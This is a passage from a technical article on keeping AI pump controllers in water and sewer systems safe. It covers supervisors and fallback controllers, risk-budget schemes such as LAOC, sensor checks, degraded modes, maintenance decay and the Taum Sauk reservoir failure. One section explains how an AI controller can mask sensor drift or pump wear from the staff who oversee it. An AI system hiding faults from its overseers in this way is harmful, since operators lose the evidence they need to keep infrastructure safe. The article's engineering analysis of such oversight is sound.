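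A later version also learns how wrong the simple model is. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives both an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. The supervisor accepts a command only if the whole band of likely levels lies within the limits. Ledesma tested it on a set-up modelled on the Danish town of Bjerringbro, with a starting model that assumed 40 per cent of the tank's true size and half the true demand. For the first few hours the band was wide, and the supervisor intervened while the level was still far from the limits. As the predictions improved, it let the level come closer to the limits. After about six hours it intervened only to make sure that the tank renewed its water often enough, which Ledesma had required to keep the water from growing stale.

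This is encouraging, but two features of the program weaken its protection. It may exceed a limit, at a penalty, when it can't find a command that respects all of them. And if the uncertainty on either side of the estimate grows to more than half the permitted range, the program ignores the uncertainty and uses the estimate alone. Ledesma did this so that the calculation would always have a solution. But it removes the caution when the prediction is least reliable, so a town would do better to hand control to plain float-switch rules at that point.

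### Limiting accumulated risk

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures*, measure safety against a trusted controller instead of against fixed limits. Their method, LAOC, gives every hour a risk score. The score grows with the square of the difference between the water in the tank and its nominal amount, and with the square of the energy that the pump uses. At every hour of the day, the total so far has to satisfy

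actual risk so far ≤ (1 + δ) × trusted controller's risk so far

With δ = 0.4, the AI controller is allowed to accumulate up to 40 per cent more risk than the trusted controller would have. The program works out what the trusted controller would have done by simulating it on a virtual tank that supplies the same demand as the real one.

Checking the inequality hour by hour is not enough. Suppose the trusted controller has accumulated 100 points of risk, so the limit is 140, and the AI controller has used all 140. Suppose also that only the tank level adds risk, and that the virtual tank holds exactly its nominal 40 cubic metres while the real one holds 34. In the next hour, the trusted controller adds nothing, so the limit stays at 140. The real tank starts that hour at 34, so it adds 6² = 36 points whatever the pump does, and the total rises to 176, which exceeds the limit.

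LAOC therefore keeps part of the allowance in reserve. Let *a* be the virtual tank's distance from its nominal content and *g* the gap between the two tanks. The real tank's score for the hour is (*a* + *g*)², which is never more than (1 + δ)*a*² + (1 + 1/δ)*g*². The growing limit pays for the part with *a*, and the reserve has to pay for the part with *g* in every hour that is left. In its simplest form:

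reserve = (1 + 1/δ) × hours left × *g*²

If the program now copies the trusted controller's commands, both tanks gain and lose the same amounts of water, so the gap stays constant and the reserve covers its cost until the end of the day. Copying the trusted controller is therefore always permissible, so the guarantee holds for any demand and any AI controller, however poor. With ten hours left, δ = 0.4 and a gap of 6 cubic metres, the reserve would have to be 1,260 points, so LAOC would not have let the tank in the example drift that far. When the AI controller's command would use up the reserve, the program instead sends the nearest permissible command, or mixes the AI's command with the trusted one in a proportion that it recalculates every hour.

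### Why a fixed blend gives no guarantee

Without the accounting, a fixed blend of 20 per cent of the AI controller's command and 80 per cent of the trusted controller's can overflow the tank even when the trusted controller commands no flow. Suppose the example tank is at 4.7 m at night and nobody is drawing water, so the trusted controller commands zero throughout. If a faulty AI controller commands 160 cubic metres an hour, the blended command is 32 cubic metres an hour. The tank has room for 60 cubic metres, so it overflows in less than two hours.

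Yang and colleagues prove that if the AI controller's error has no limit, no finite δ can cover the risk of a blend that gives its command a fixed share. The blend's error is that share of the AI controller's error, so it has no limit either. A real pump's maximum output limits the error, but on a calm day the trusted controller may accumulate hardly any risk, and the risk from even a modest error is then many times as large.

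Blending the two controllers' commands can work if the weights depend on the system's state. Jäger and colleagues describe designs in which the fallback's share grows towards 100 per cent as the system approaches a limit. For the tank, the share could rise from zero at 4.4 m to 100 per cent at 4.7 m, at which point the pump stops. The commands change more smoothly than with a switch. However, opposing commands can cancel out and leave the system stuck in between, which makes such a design hard to certify.

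### LAOC's results

Yang and colleagues tested LAOC in simulation on buildings 75 m high, with 80-cubic-metre roof tanks that supply the taps and the fire protection. The AI controller was a small neural network that set how much to pump each hour. They had trained it on water use in four university residence halls, scaled up tenfold, and on Californian electricity prices and carbon emissions from 2022. The test covered 20 buildings for a year, using demand derived from two other halls and prices and emissions from 2023. In a second test, they added large random errors to the demand.

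| Controller | Average energy cost (US$) | Average carbon (kg) | Worst risk ratio | Worst risk ratio, disturbed demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted controller | 7,344 | 17,994 | 2.04 | 4.09 |
| Neural network alone | 6,169 | 16,123 | 6.17 | 11.00 |
| LAOC, δ = 0.4 | 6,872 | 17,037 | 2.76 | 4.36 |
| LAOC, δ = 0.8 | 6,690 | 16,526 | 3.40 | 5.68 |
| Fixed blend, 20 per cent network | 7,190 | 17,668 | 2.44 | 3.32 |

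The neural network alone cut energy costs by 16 per cent, but in one 24-hour example it let a tank fall to 10 cubic metres, a quarter of the nominal amount. LAOC never broke its risk limit, and it cut costs by 6 per cent with δ = 0.4 and 9 per cent with δ = 0.8. A utility would give up about half of the possible saving for a guarantee that the controller stays within that limit.

The risk ratios probably compare each controller with the best possible control in hindsight. They cannot be relative to the trusted controller, because that controller scores 2.04. If they use that hindsight baseline, they fit the guarantee, since LAOC's worst result with δ = 0.4 was 2.76, below 1.4 × 2.04 = 2.86. The fixed blend looks safer than LAOC in the table only because it used a different trusted controller, whose worst ratio was 1.14. On at least one day, the blend therefore ran more than twice that controller's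 risk.

A poorly chosen trusted controller can perform worse than the AI controller it is meant to restrain. In the same experiment, one candidate was a predictive controller with a learned forecast of demand. Its worst ratio was 6.19 in the ordinary test and 41.2 with disturbed demand, far worse than the neural network's. A fallback that relies on a learned forecast can fail in the same unusual conditions as the AI controller.

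### Where the guarantees stop

LAOC limits accumulated risk, so it can still let the water level fall too low. Suppose the trusted controller would have kept the tank 10 cubic metres below nominal for 23 hours, which adds up to 2,300 points if only the level counts. If the real tank has done the same so far, δ = 0.4 leaves a margin of 920 points. With one hour left, the reserve formula allows a gap of 16 cubic metres between the two tanks. The real tank may then fall to about 14 cubic metres, when the trusted controller would have kept it at 30. If the sprinklers need 20, the building loses its fire protection even though LAOC has met its guarantee.

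The allowance also grows as the trusted controller performs worse, so the AI controller gets the most freedom when conditions are worst. LAOC can penalise low levels more heavily than high ones, which helps but doesn't guarantee a minimum level. The simplest remedy is to let LAOC work only between fixed thresholds like those of the example tank. The thresholds then protect the tank, and the accounting limits how far the AI controller departs from normal practice between them.

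All three designs also assume that the sensor readings are accurate. If a fault or an intruder holds the level reading at 3 m, the supervisor will pass every command while the tank overflows. LAOC also needs an accurate figure for demand, or its virtual tank will drift away from what the trusted controller would have done.

The fallback controller and its equipment also have to be sound. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicate computers remain vulnerable to shared faults, including design errors, and recommends different algorithms or kinds of sensor instead. At a pumping station, the fallback and the AI controller will usually share the pump and power supply, and often the PLC, so the supervisor can protect the town from a bad command but not from a burnt-out motor. The supervisor's logic also has to be correct, so it should be short enough for engineers to test thoroughly.

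### Switching back and forth

A supervisor that returns control as soon as the danger has passed may have to take it away again almost at once. Suppose the town draws 60 cubic metres an hour, the AI controller has a fault that makes it run the pump constantly, and the supervisor takes over when the water level reaches 4.7 m but hands back at 4.69 m. The level rises that centimetre in just over a minute with the pump on and falls back in two with it off. The pump therefore starts nearly 19 times an hour, which can overheat a large motor, and each start sends a pressure wave down the pipe. Ledesma's laboratory tank showed a milder form of this repeated switching at its lower limit.

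The usual remedy is hysteresis, a gap between the level at which the fallback takes over and the level at which it hands back control. If the utility wants the AI controller to have at least an hour before the next takeover even in the worst case, the upper return level is 4.7 − 0.8 = 3.9 m and the lower one is 1.4 + 0.6 = 2.0 m. With the same fault and demand, the pump then starts about every four and a quarter hours. However, a wide gap keeps the fallback in charge longer than necessary after a false alarm. *Synergistic Simplex* mentions a variant called Neural Simplex that passes some information from the safe controller to the learned one to make needless takeovers rarer.

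The transfer can also do damage. Many simple controllers keep a running total of past errors, and in an idle fallback controller this total may grow for weeks. If the AI controller is running the pump at 60 cubic metres an hour and the fallback's stored output is 150, the flow jumps by 90 at transfer, which can burst an old pipe or stir up sediment. The standard precaution is to keep resetting the idle controller to the pump's current command, so that it starts from 60 and moves gradually from there.

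Gradual movement takes time, however, and the thresholds have to allow for it. If the pump may slow down by only 10 cubic metres an hour each minute, a stop from full speed takes 16 minutes instead of five. The pump adds 27 cubic metres at the full rate during the ten minutes of detection, and another 21 as it slows down. Together these raise the level by 0.24 m, so the upper threshold has to drop from 4.7 to 4.66 m. The difference is small here, but in a sewage well with five minutes to spare, a gentle stop or start could use up all five.

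### Returning control to the AI

In Jäger and colleagues' design, the supervisor returns control to the learned controller when the robot is back inside a small region around its path where the fallback is provably stable. Shrinking this region by 10 and 20 per cent to discourage rapid switching made no consistent difference, probably because the region already lay well inside the set of recoverable states. The design has no minimum waiting time, since the robot's state is enough to determine whether the handback is safe.

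That rule does not depend on why the AI controller went wrong. This makes sense for a robot whose fault passes in a few seconds, but in a waterworks the cause may well persist, for instance a broken flow meter or a season unlike any in the training data. Handing control back would still be safe, in the sense that the fallback could take over again, but the tank level would keep moving between the two thresholds. A utility should therefore hand control back only when the level is between 2.0 and 3.9 m and the AI controller's inputs are valid again. If the supervisor has had to step in twice within a day, say, the fallback should stay in charge until a person has found the reason.

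While the AI controller waits to regain control, it can keep calculating commands without having them carried out, and the supervisor can record how many it would have rejected. Running this test for a full day covers both the night hours, when electricity is cheap, and the morning peak. The result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the water level responds to the fallback's commands, so the AI controller never has to deal with the consequences of its own. For the first day or two after the handback, the utility could therefore narrow the thresholds to, say, 1.8 and 4.3 m, to leave more time to respond to a second failure.

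## Running with missing sensors, links or forecasts

The supervisor and the fallback controller need accurate water-level readings as much as the AI controller does. Gauges fail, radio links drop out and forecasts arrive late, often while everything else is working. Handing the whole system to its simplest controller each time would be safe but wasteful, so a utility also needs degraded modes, which are planned ways of running with fewer functions or less information than normal. Somebody has to choose and test the set-points for these modes before they are needed.

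### A ladder for the example tank

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Real Time Control of Urban Drainage Networks* (2006), a guide to conventional sewer automation, gives the basic rule that a system should drop automatically to the next lower mode its remaining parts can support when it loses something its current mode needs. Optimising control, the most demanding mode, needs instruments, PLCs, communications, two central servers, a rain forecast and a running hydraulic model. Automatic control at a single site needs only instruments and a PLC.

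Suppose the example tank has three level gauges wired to the PLC that runs its pump, and flow meters on the inlet and outlet. The AI controller sits at the control centre, reaches the site by radio and uses a forecast of demand. The town draws 1,440 cubic metres a day, or 60 an hour on average. A reasonable ladder would then be:

| Missing | Trigger | How the tank runs | What is lost | How long it can last |
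|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | No update for 2 hours, or demand 30 per cent off the forecast for 3 hours | The centre reacts to the current level | Filling ahead of peaks and in cheap hours | Weeks |
| Link to the centre | No heartbeat for 5 minutes | The PLC starts the pump at 2 m and stops it at 4 m | Coordination with other sites, remote alarms | Until the next daily visit |
| One gauge of three | More than 0.2 m from the middle reading for 10 minutes | The AI controller continues on two gauges | A majority if the gauges disagree | One week |
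| All gauges | No valid level for 10 minutes | The PLC pumps to a timetable | Any response to unusual demand | One day |

When losses coincide, such as a gauge failing while the link is down, the system runs in the lowest mode that any one of them requires.

For this tank, the forecast mainly saves money, because the pump can supply more than the highest ordinary demand of 120 cubic metres an hour, but in a sewer a forecast can prevent floods. Across the ten storms that Tian and colleagues simulated, about 1.17 million cubic metres flooded or overflowed under the stations' water-level rules, compared with 0.26 million under language-model agents that read official weather warnings. Those rules are also the agents' fallback, so a handover during a storm could more than quadruple the spill. The warnings don't explain all of the difference, since the agents also had written operating experience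 and ran the pumps harder. EPA notes that forecasts are less accurate for larger storms, so the trigger should check whether forecasts have been accurate as well as whether they have arrived.

After a pump loses its link to the control centre, local control works only if the tank's level signal reaches the pump's PLC without passing through the centre. If the tank is on a hill and the pump is in the valley, one radio failure may cut the pump off from both the centre and the level signal. *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures* (2026) argues for giving each site its own learned controller, trained to work with local readings and whatever its neighbours can send, so that the network would lose less when the centre fails. But its example is traffic lights, and every site would need a fallback for its learned controller.

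The system can keep the same controller after losing one gauge. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of how automated systems recover from attacks, calls this shallow recovery, in which the system drops the faulty part and keeps its controller. Deep recovery switches to a controller built for recovery. The one-week limit is based on the risk of a second failure. If each gauge fails once in two years on average, the chance that one of the remaining two fails is about 2 per cent within a week and 22 per cent within three months.

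The timetable has the shortest time limit because its errors add up. The pump has to run for nine hours a day to deliver 1,440 cubic metres, for example three hours in every eight. Ignoring the difference between day and night demand, the level then swings between 2.25 and 3.75 m, leaving a margin of 1.25 m, or 250 cubic metres, above and below. If the town uses 17 per cent more water than usual, the margin lasts about a day, and if it uses 10 per cent more, almost 42 hours. A fire that draws 200 cubic metres an hour while the pump is off can use up the margin in 75 minutes, so a call to the fire brigade should also start the pump.

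### Heartbeats and lost links

A heartbeat is a counter that one computer increases at regular intervals while a second computer monitors it. If the counter stops for longer than a set time, the second computer treats the link as lost. In the example tank, the level rises by less than 7 cm during a five-minute wait, even with the pump at full rate and no demand. The sewage well that fills in five minutes during a storm needs a limit of seconds. The control program itself has to increase the counter, because a counter run by the communications card would keep increasing after the program had frozen.

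When a heartbeat signal stops, the cause is often a power cut at the other end. For *Report on redundancy and impacts of data uncertainty* (Leitão, Carbajal and colleagues, 2016), the partners in CENTAUR, a European project to build a flood-control gate for sewers, scored possible failures for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Loss of power to the gate came first, with 64 points out of 125, and loss of power to the communications hub scored 48. These scores are opinions about single failures, but they suggest that the radio and the PLC should have their own batteries.

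Late data can also do harm. In the same project's simulations, a simple controller held the water level less well the further the gauge was from the gate, because it kept making corrections before the effect of the last one had reached the gauge. Each reading should therefore include its measurement time, so that the PLC can reject old readings.

The pump manufacturer Grundfos has tested lost links on a predictive controller, which coordinates pumps using live readings, past data and a hydraulic model. Chew, Biegel and colleagues (2025), in *Lab test evaluation of a dynamic sewer control solution*, built a small network in which two tanks pumped into a third. With every link working, the controller reduced overflow by 28 to 69 per cent compared with fixed level rules. The controller and each station monitor each other's counters. With every command, the controller also sends the station instructions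 to follow if the link fails. If the failure lasts longer, a second set of fallback set-points applies.

The team then cut off the first station during a simulated storm. After 30 minutes without a link, its tank had gathered extra water, which it released on reconnection. After 120 minutes, the tank was full. Its fallback mode had held back nearly all the outflow, although the third tank was emptying faster than usual and had room. Chew and colleagues call this a demonstration of robust fallback, which seems generous, since a full tank in a storm is about to spill if it hasn't already, and they give no overflow volume. They do say that the PLC's fallback was only partly built. A fallback flow that suits a half-hour gap can be wrong for a two-hour one, so the second set of fallback set-points is worth testing in heavy rain.

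### Checking a single reading

A range check rejects impossible values, such as a level of 7 m in a tank that overflows at 5 m. A rate check rejects readings that change faster than the water level could. The pump can raise the level in the example tank by at most 1.3 cm a minute, and hydrants drawing 200 cubic metres an hour can lower it by 1.7 cm a minute. A limit of 5 cm a minute allows for ripples and still catches a reading that jumps by half a metre. However, a burst main that drained more than 600 cubic metres an hour would also exceed this limit, so the PLC should both discard the reading and raise an alarm.

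Neither check catches a gauge stuck at a believable value. EPA recommends measuring how much the signal fluctuates, because a working sensor's readings always vary slightly and a perfectly constant signal suggests a fault. Its guide converts each check into a confidence score from 0 to 100 and uses the lowest. In its example, a missing value is replaced by the last one received, and confidence reaches zero after five minutes of missing data. According to the guide, PLCs seldom ran such checks themselves, except possibly the range check. Where that is still true, a site that loses its link to the centre also loses the checks, at the time when it has to rely on its own gauges.

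With three gauges, the PLC can use the median, or middle reading. If they show 2.98, 3.02 and 4.60 m, the median is 3.02 m, whereas the average would be 3.53 m. One faulty gauge cannot move the median outside the range of the other two. But if two gauges share a blocked pipe, the median can be wrong even when the third gauge is right. Slow drift from poor maintenance can also stay within every limit for weeks.

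With only two gauges, the PLC cannot use a majority vote to settle a disagreement. The cautious rule is to use the higher reading to decide when to stop the pump and the lower reading to decide when to start it. If one gauge shows more than 4 m and the other less than 2 m, this rule requires the pump to stop and start at the same time, so the PLC needs other evidence.

### The water-balance check

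Water that enters the tank and doesn't leave has to raise the level. If the inlet meter shows 160 cubic metres an hour and the outlet meter 100, the tank gains 60, and the level should rise by

(160 − 100) ÷ 200 = 0.3 m an hour

Suppose the gauge shows no rise after an hour. The gauge may be stuck, 60 cubic metres an hour may be leaking away, or one of the flow meters may be wrong. The check alone is not enough to identify the fault, and the faults need different responses. If the gauge is stuck at 3 m, the tank overflows in under seven hours unless the pump stops. If the tank is leaking, stopping the pump empties it sooner. Keeping the pump on is better for now, provided the float switch at 4.9 m works.

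Stopping the pump for half an hour narrows the possibilities:

| Fault | Change on the gauge in half an hour with the pump off |
|---|---|
| Gauge stuck | None |
| Inlet meter reads 60 too high | Falls 0.25 m |
| Leak of 60 | Falls 0.40 m |
| Outlet meter reads 60 too low | Falls 0.40 m |

Someone still has to look for a leak before concluding that the outlet meter is faulty. The check would also miss an intruder who falsified all the readings consistently. But the balance can expose faults that no check on a single signal would find. EPA mentions an organisation that had wired a major gate backwards, so it showed open when shut, and did not notice for years. Comparing the gate's indicated position with the flow through it should have revealed the error.

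### Estimated readings

The same arithmetic can replace a lost gauge. The PLC starts from the last trusted level, adds the metered inflow and subtracts the metered outflow. If each meter is wrong by 2 per cent, in opposite directions, the estimate drifts by 58 cubic metres a day, or 0.29 m of water level. The 1.25 m margin then lasts about four days, compared with one day under the timetable. But the water balance can no longer serve as a check, because the level now comes from the same two meters.

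Engineers call a calculated reading of this kind a software sensor. It is especially important for an AI controller because a neural network usually requires a number for every input, so something has to replace a missing reading. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) shows that zero can be a bad substitute. The experiment set failed traffic sensors to zero, in bursts that averaged 20 time steps and affected about 16 per cent of readings. Controllers trained without such failures became very unreliable. A tank controller that received a zero would presumably treat the tank as empty and run the pump until the tank overflowed.

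*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems* (Hajgató, Paál and Gyires-Tóth, 2020) trains a controller to set pump speeds from pressures measured across the network, and proposes taking the pressures from a hydraulic simulation if those measurements are unavailable. *Robust Sensor Data Validation with Deep Learning* (Palmitessa, Amundsen and Mariegaard, 2025) instead uses neural networks to detect faulty drainage readings and estimate replacements.

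On ordinary data, missing sensor readings seem to make predictions only modestly worse. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) hid recent readings from a learned model of a treatment plant in 64 randomly chosen periods. A short outage of one sensor raised the error in predicted ammonium by 2.2 per cent. The longest outage, which affected several sensors, raised the ammonium error by 6.3 per cent and the nitrate error by 9.6 per cent.

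*Evaluating Time Series Models for Urban Wastewater Management* (Singh, Ling and colleagues, 2025) used three years of hourly data from Duisburg, Germany, to predict how full an overflow basin would be over the next 12 hours. It compared six types of neural network, each in two versions. One version received 35 signals and rain forecasts, while the other received only the basin's own level, as it would after a network failure. On average, the two versions were often about equally accurate, largely because little happens in the sewer most of the time. On the fifth of the data with the steepest changes, the versions with all the signals were clearly better. The study tested forecasting, not control, but a utility that judged its backup model by average error would overestimate its accuracy during storms, when the basin fills.

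Like a learned forecast, a learned estimator may fail in the same conditions as the AI controller, particularly if both were trained on the same records. Suppose those records contain no demand above 120 cubic metres an hour, and a fire draws 200 while the pump is off. The tank falls by 1 m an hour, but the estimator shows a fall of 0.6 m an hour. Starting from 2.4 m, the estimate takes an hour and forty minutes to reach the supervisor's threshold of 1.4 m. By then the real level is 0.73 m, below the minimum, and the supervisor has allowed every command. The fallback controller should therefore use the metered balance or the timetable, whose errors are easier to bound, and leave learned estimates to the AI controller.

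### Inputs unlike the training data

A detector of unfamiliar inputs might have raised an alarm during that fire. One common design uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to copy its outputs on the training data. The copy is good for familiar inputs and tends to be poor for new ones, so the difference between the outputs serves as an alarm score. Such a detector can respond to extreme values and also to unusual combinations, such as a demand of 120 cubic metres an hour, normal at breakfast, occurring at three in the morning.

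*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses this design for robots. Learned controllers can often cope with brief, mild novelty, so it looks for several unfamiliar observations in a row and combines them with a measure of how uncertain the robot's next action is. More elaborate scores don't necessarily help. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the likelihood a model assigned to each observed change with that of the reverse change. This had no demonstrable advantage, and using only the forward likelihood detected problems sooner. The paper also warns that these alarms can prompt a switch to a fallback controller but cannot guarantee safety.

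One reason is that unfamiliar conditions are not always dangerous. A public holiday may be new to the software but harmless, while a gauge stuck at 3 m is a fault that produces a familiar reading. An exceptional storm will also set off the detector, just when the AI controller may be most useful. Handing over to level rules could then cause the flood it was meant to prevent, but a learned controller operating outside the conditions it was trained on could do worse. For a tank, it seems sensible to respond to a first alarm by narrowing the supervisor's thresholds, and to hand over only if the alarm persists or a second check fails.

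### False alarms and missed faults

If a utility has 200 sensors that each trip falsely once a year, and every trip causes a fallback, it will have 200 needless fallbacks a year, or almost four a week. If each lasts 12 hours until someone checks the site, they add up to 100 days. With ten real faults a year, 95 per cent of the alarms would be false, and operators would soon learn to ignore them.

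Voting sharply reduces the number of needless fallbacks. Suppose the utility installs three sensors at each of the 200 points, and a fallback requires two simultaneous trips at the same point. If the trips are independent and last 12 hours, the utility can expect fewer than two needless fallbacks a year. The drawback is that it needs 600 sensors, and staff still have to look into their single trips, nearly 12 a week. It also helps to limit the response so that one doubtful gauge moves only one site down one step.

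Waiting for a fault to persist is cheaper. If one reading in a thousand is a random glitch and readings arrive every minute, a single gauge produces more than 500 glitches a year, but almost never three in a row. Waiting for the third reading takes two extra minutes, during which the tank level falls by less than 3 cm. In the sewage well, the wait would use up two of the five minutes available.

The limit on the water-balance check involves a similar trade-off. Suppose the check runs every half hour and ordinary measurement errors scatter the result with a standard deviation of 2 cm. An alarm limit of 4 cm then gives about two false alarms a day. A limit of 8 cm gives about one a year, but a leak has to reach 32 cubic metres an hour, more than half of the town's average use, before the check has an even chance of detecting it in any one half hour. A second check over four hours, with a limit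 of 20 cm, would detect a leak half that size, because the missing water adds up to 32 cm while the 2 per cent meter errors account for about 10 cm.

The slower check is fast enough for the tank but not for the sewage well, so the well's limits have to be tight enough to cause some false alarms. These matter less in dry weather if the fallback is a pair of float switches that can then run the pump almost as well as the AI controller. In a storm, each false alarm may mean that the network misses pumping it should have done before the rain arrived.

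## When maintenance lapses

Float switches, spare pumps and backup batteries do nothing on an ordinary day, so if one breaks, the water keeps flowing, the displays look normal and nobody has a reason to visit the site. This is a hidden failure, a fault in standby or protective equipment that shows only when somebody tests the equipment or an emergency requires it.

The equipment deteriorates while it sits unused. Grease builds up on a float, a battery loses its charge, and a valve that nobody turns seizes. An AI controller that works well can add to the problem by leaving this equipment unused for longer. A simple rule that filled the tank up to the float every night also tested the float. If the AI controller keeps the water below the supervisor's threshold of 4.7 m, the float at 4.9 m may stay dry and untested for years.

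### What a missed test costs

Engineers describe this decay with a failure rate, λ, which counts only the failures that are dangerous and that no automatic check detects. If the rate is constant, the chance that a device has failed by *t* years after its last successful test is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), or about λ*t* when that number is small. The chance is zero just after a test and about λT just before the next one, T years later. The average over the interval is therefore about half of λT:

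average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT ÷ 2

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a protective function does not work when it is called on. Suppose that one float switch in a hundred fails each year, so λ is 0.01:

| Years between tests | Average probability of failure on demand | Chance of having failed by the end | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 1.0% | SIL 2 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 4.9% | SIL 1 |
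| 10 | 0.048 | 9.5% | SIL 1 |
| 25 | 0.115 | 22% | None |

The last column refers to safety integrity levels (SIL), the four grades of the standard IEC 61508, which also sets development methods for each grade. *Introduction to reliability of safety systems* (Schönbeck, 2007) gives the bands for functions that are rarely called on. SIL 2 covers average probabilities of failure on demand from 0.001 to 0.01, and SIL 1 covers those from 0.01 to 0.1. If a utility skips its yearly tests for ten years, the switch becomes almost ten times more likely to fail when needed and drops one grade.

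The SIL grade applies to the whole protective function, not just the float. If the relay and the contactor that cuts the pump's power each have the same failure rate as the float, and all three are tested yearly, the function's probability of failure on demand is 0.015, which is only SIL 1.

The formula also assumes that a test finds every fault and leaves the device as good as new. Schönbeck gives the example of partly closing a valve, which shows that the valve isn't stuck but not that it will close fully and seal. Similarly, lifting a float by hand shows that the switch works but not that rising water will lift the float. If the yearly test misses a fifth of the dangerous faults, these accumulate from the day of installation. Over ten years they add 0.01 to the average, and the total is 0.014 instead of 0.005. Old equipment may do worse still, because corrosion and wear tend to raise the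 failure rate.

### The Taum Sauk reservoir

The failure of the Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri in December 2005 shows how quickly protective equipment can decay. The reservoir's level instruments were only a year old. The control system used conventional PLCs and no AI.

Taum Sauk is a pumped-storage plant. The utility AmerenUE pumped water up to a reservoir on a flattened mountain top, usually at night, and let it run back through turbines when it needed power. The reservoir held 5.4 million cubic metres behind a ring-shaped dam of loose rock with a 3 m concrete wall on top. No river fed the reservoir, so it could overflow only if the pumps ran too long, and its builders gave it no spillway.

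In autumn 2004, AmerenUE lined the reservoir to stop leaks and replaced all the level instruments. The old ones had been bolted to the concrete, but new bolts would have pierced the liner. *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), an independent investigation for the federal energy regulator, describes how plastic pipes were instead run down the slope and tied to two steel cables anchored only at the top and bottom. Pressure gauges hung deep inside one of the pipes, and the PLC calculated the water level from the pressure above them. When the ties failed, the pipe bowed sideways and pulled the gauges upwards. With less water above the gauges, the PLC calculated a level lower than the true one.

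The PLC was meant to stop the last pump when the water was 30 cm below the lowest point of the wall, which left little room for such an error. Even on a sound mounting, the gauges could be wrong by 18 cm, according to the *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) by staff at FERC, the regulator.

On 25 September 2005, the remains of Hurricane Rita drove waves over the wall, and repairing the damage took five truckloads of gravel. Two days later, staff noticed that the water was higher than the gauges showed. They took one of the three gauges out of the average and added 12 cm to the result in software. In early October they found that the pipes had come loose, and lowered the levels at which the pumps stopped by 60 cm "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls". A diver said that the pipes could be straightened but needed a new fastening. The design was ready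 on 25 October and the materials by 23 November, but AmerenUE had trouble booking the diver and put the repair off until spring. In the meantime, staff checked the level by eye once a week.

The backup was two probes that detected water by contact. In November 2004 they hung 30 and 24 cm below the wall's lowest point, and either one could stop the pumps. Both worked when staff dipped them in water. After some false trips, an engineering consultant added a one-minute delay and later changed the program so that both probes had to be wet. Someone also raised the probes to 18 and 10 cm below the top of the wall beside them, and the investigators never established when or why. The new positions may have looked safe, but the dam had settled unevenly over four decades, and 33 wall panels elsewhere were lower than the upper probe. The lowest panel was below both probes, so water would pour over it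 before reaching either one.

Nobody formally tested changes to the program. In September 2005, a wrong name in the code cut one of the two pumps off from the probes. The error played no part in the accident, but it remained hidden until the investigation.

On the morning of 13 December, a pressure gauge in the power station showed the water 1.3 m higher than the reservoir gauges did. The lowered pump stops allowed for an error of only 0.9 m, so the automatic stop could no longer protect the wall. That night, both pumps ran for 12 minutes while the displayed level stayed flat, although the water should have risen by about 0.6 m. The PLC recorded the readings, and a water-balance check would have caught the error, but FERC found no alarm for a level that failed to rise at a normal rate.

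An operator stopped the last pump at 5.15 the next morning, shortly before it would have shut off automatically. The display showed the water a metre below the wall's lowest point, but water had already been flowing over the wall for between 8 and 21 minutes. The overflow washed out the rock beneath the wall, about 200 m of the dam gave way, and the reservoir emptied in 25 minutes. The flood destroyed a house in the state park below.

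The lower probe was probably under water by the end. FERC calculates that if either probe alone could still have stopped the pump, after a ten-second delay, the water would have peaked about 9 cm lower. The wall was about as high as the lower probe where the dam broke, so the dam might have survived. Hendron and colleagues also blame the lack of a spillway, because one big enough to carry the flow from both pumps would have prevented the failure regardless of how the instruments performed.

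An AI controller with the same readings would have made the same mistake, perhaps sooner if it had learned to store as much cheap energy as possible.

### How an AI controller can hide decay

No water utility appears to have published a case of the following problems in an AI controller, so the only evidence for them is arithmetic and their resemblance to the failure at Taum Sauk.

Retraining a model can hide a drifting sensor. Suppose the level gauge in the example tank drifts low by 1 cm a week, and an alarm compares its reading with the level predicted by a learned model. If the vendor retrains the model every month on the latest records, the predictions drift with the gauge, and the difference never exceeds 4 or 5 cm. After a year, the gauge reads 52 cm low, so when it shows 4.7 m the tank is already overflowing. With a fixed reference from the day of installation, an alarm limit of 20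 cm would have caught the drift after 20 weeks. The staff at Taum Sauk made a similar adjustment by hand when they added 12 cm to the readings and kept operating.

A model that nobody retrains becomes less accurate as the town and its pipes change. If demand grows by 3 per cent a year, the peak of 120 cubic metres an hour becomes 139 after five years. The supervisor's lower threshold of 1.4 m is then also out of date, because it allowed for a fall of 0.3 m while the pump restarts and the level now falls by 0.35 m. With the sensor error of 0.1 m, the tank can drop to 0.95 m, below its minimum. After ten years, peak demand exceeds the 160 cubic metres an hour that the pump can deliver, so the fallback controller can no longer raise the level at the peak.

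An AI controller can also hide pump wear by compensating for it. The town uses 1,440 cubic metres a day, which a new pump delivers in nine hours. Once wear has cut its output to 130 cubic metres an hour, the pump needs just over eleven hours. The controller schedules the extra time, so the level looks normal. On a fixed nine-hour timetable, the worn pump would fall 270 cubic metres short each day, and somebody would notice the level dropping by 1.35 m in a day. The compensation can hide the wear until the pump breaks or can no longer meet peak demand.

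Developers can instead train a controller to reduce wear on the pump. *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a learned correction to a conventional controller and penalises operation that wears the machine. The experiment tested wear assumptions that were up to 30 per cent too mild or too severe. Under stressful conditions, these errors raised the degradation index by at most 13 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a conventional controller. Reducing wear postpones failure, but staff still need a separate measurement to know how worn the pump is.

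The AI controller may also depend on a vendor that closes, drops the product or charges more than the town can pay. If the software runs in the vendor's cloud and the service ends, the commands and heartbeat stop and the PLC takes over. The fallback then has to run the site for months instead of until the next daily visit, possibly with operators who are out of practice. Software installed on site may keep running, which is more convenient, but nobody will correct it as it ages.

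### Self-tests

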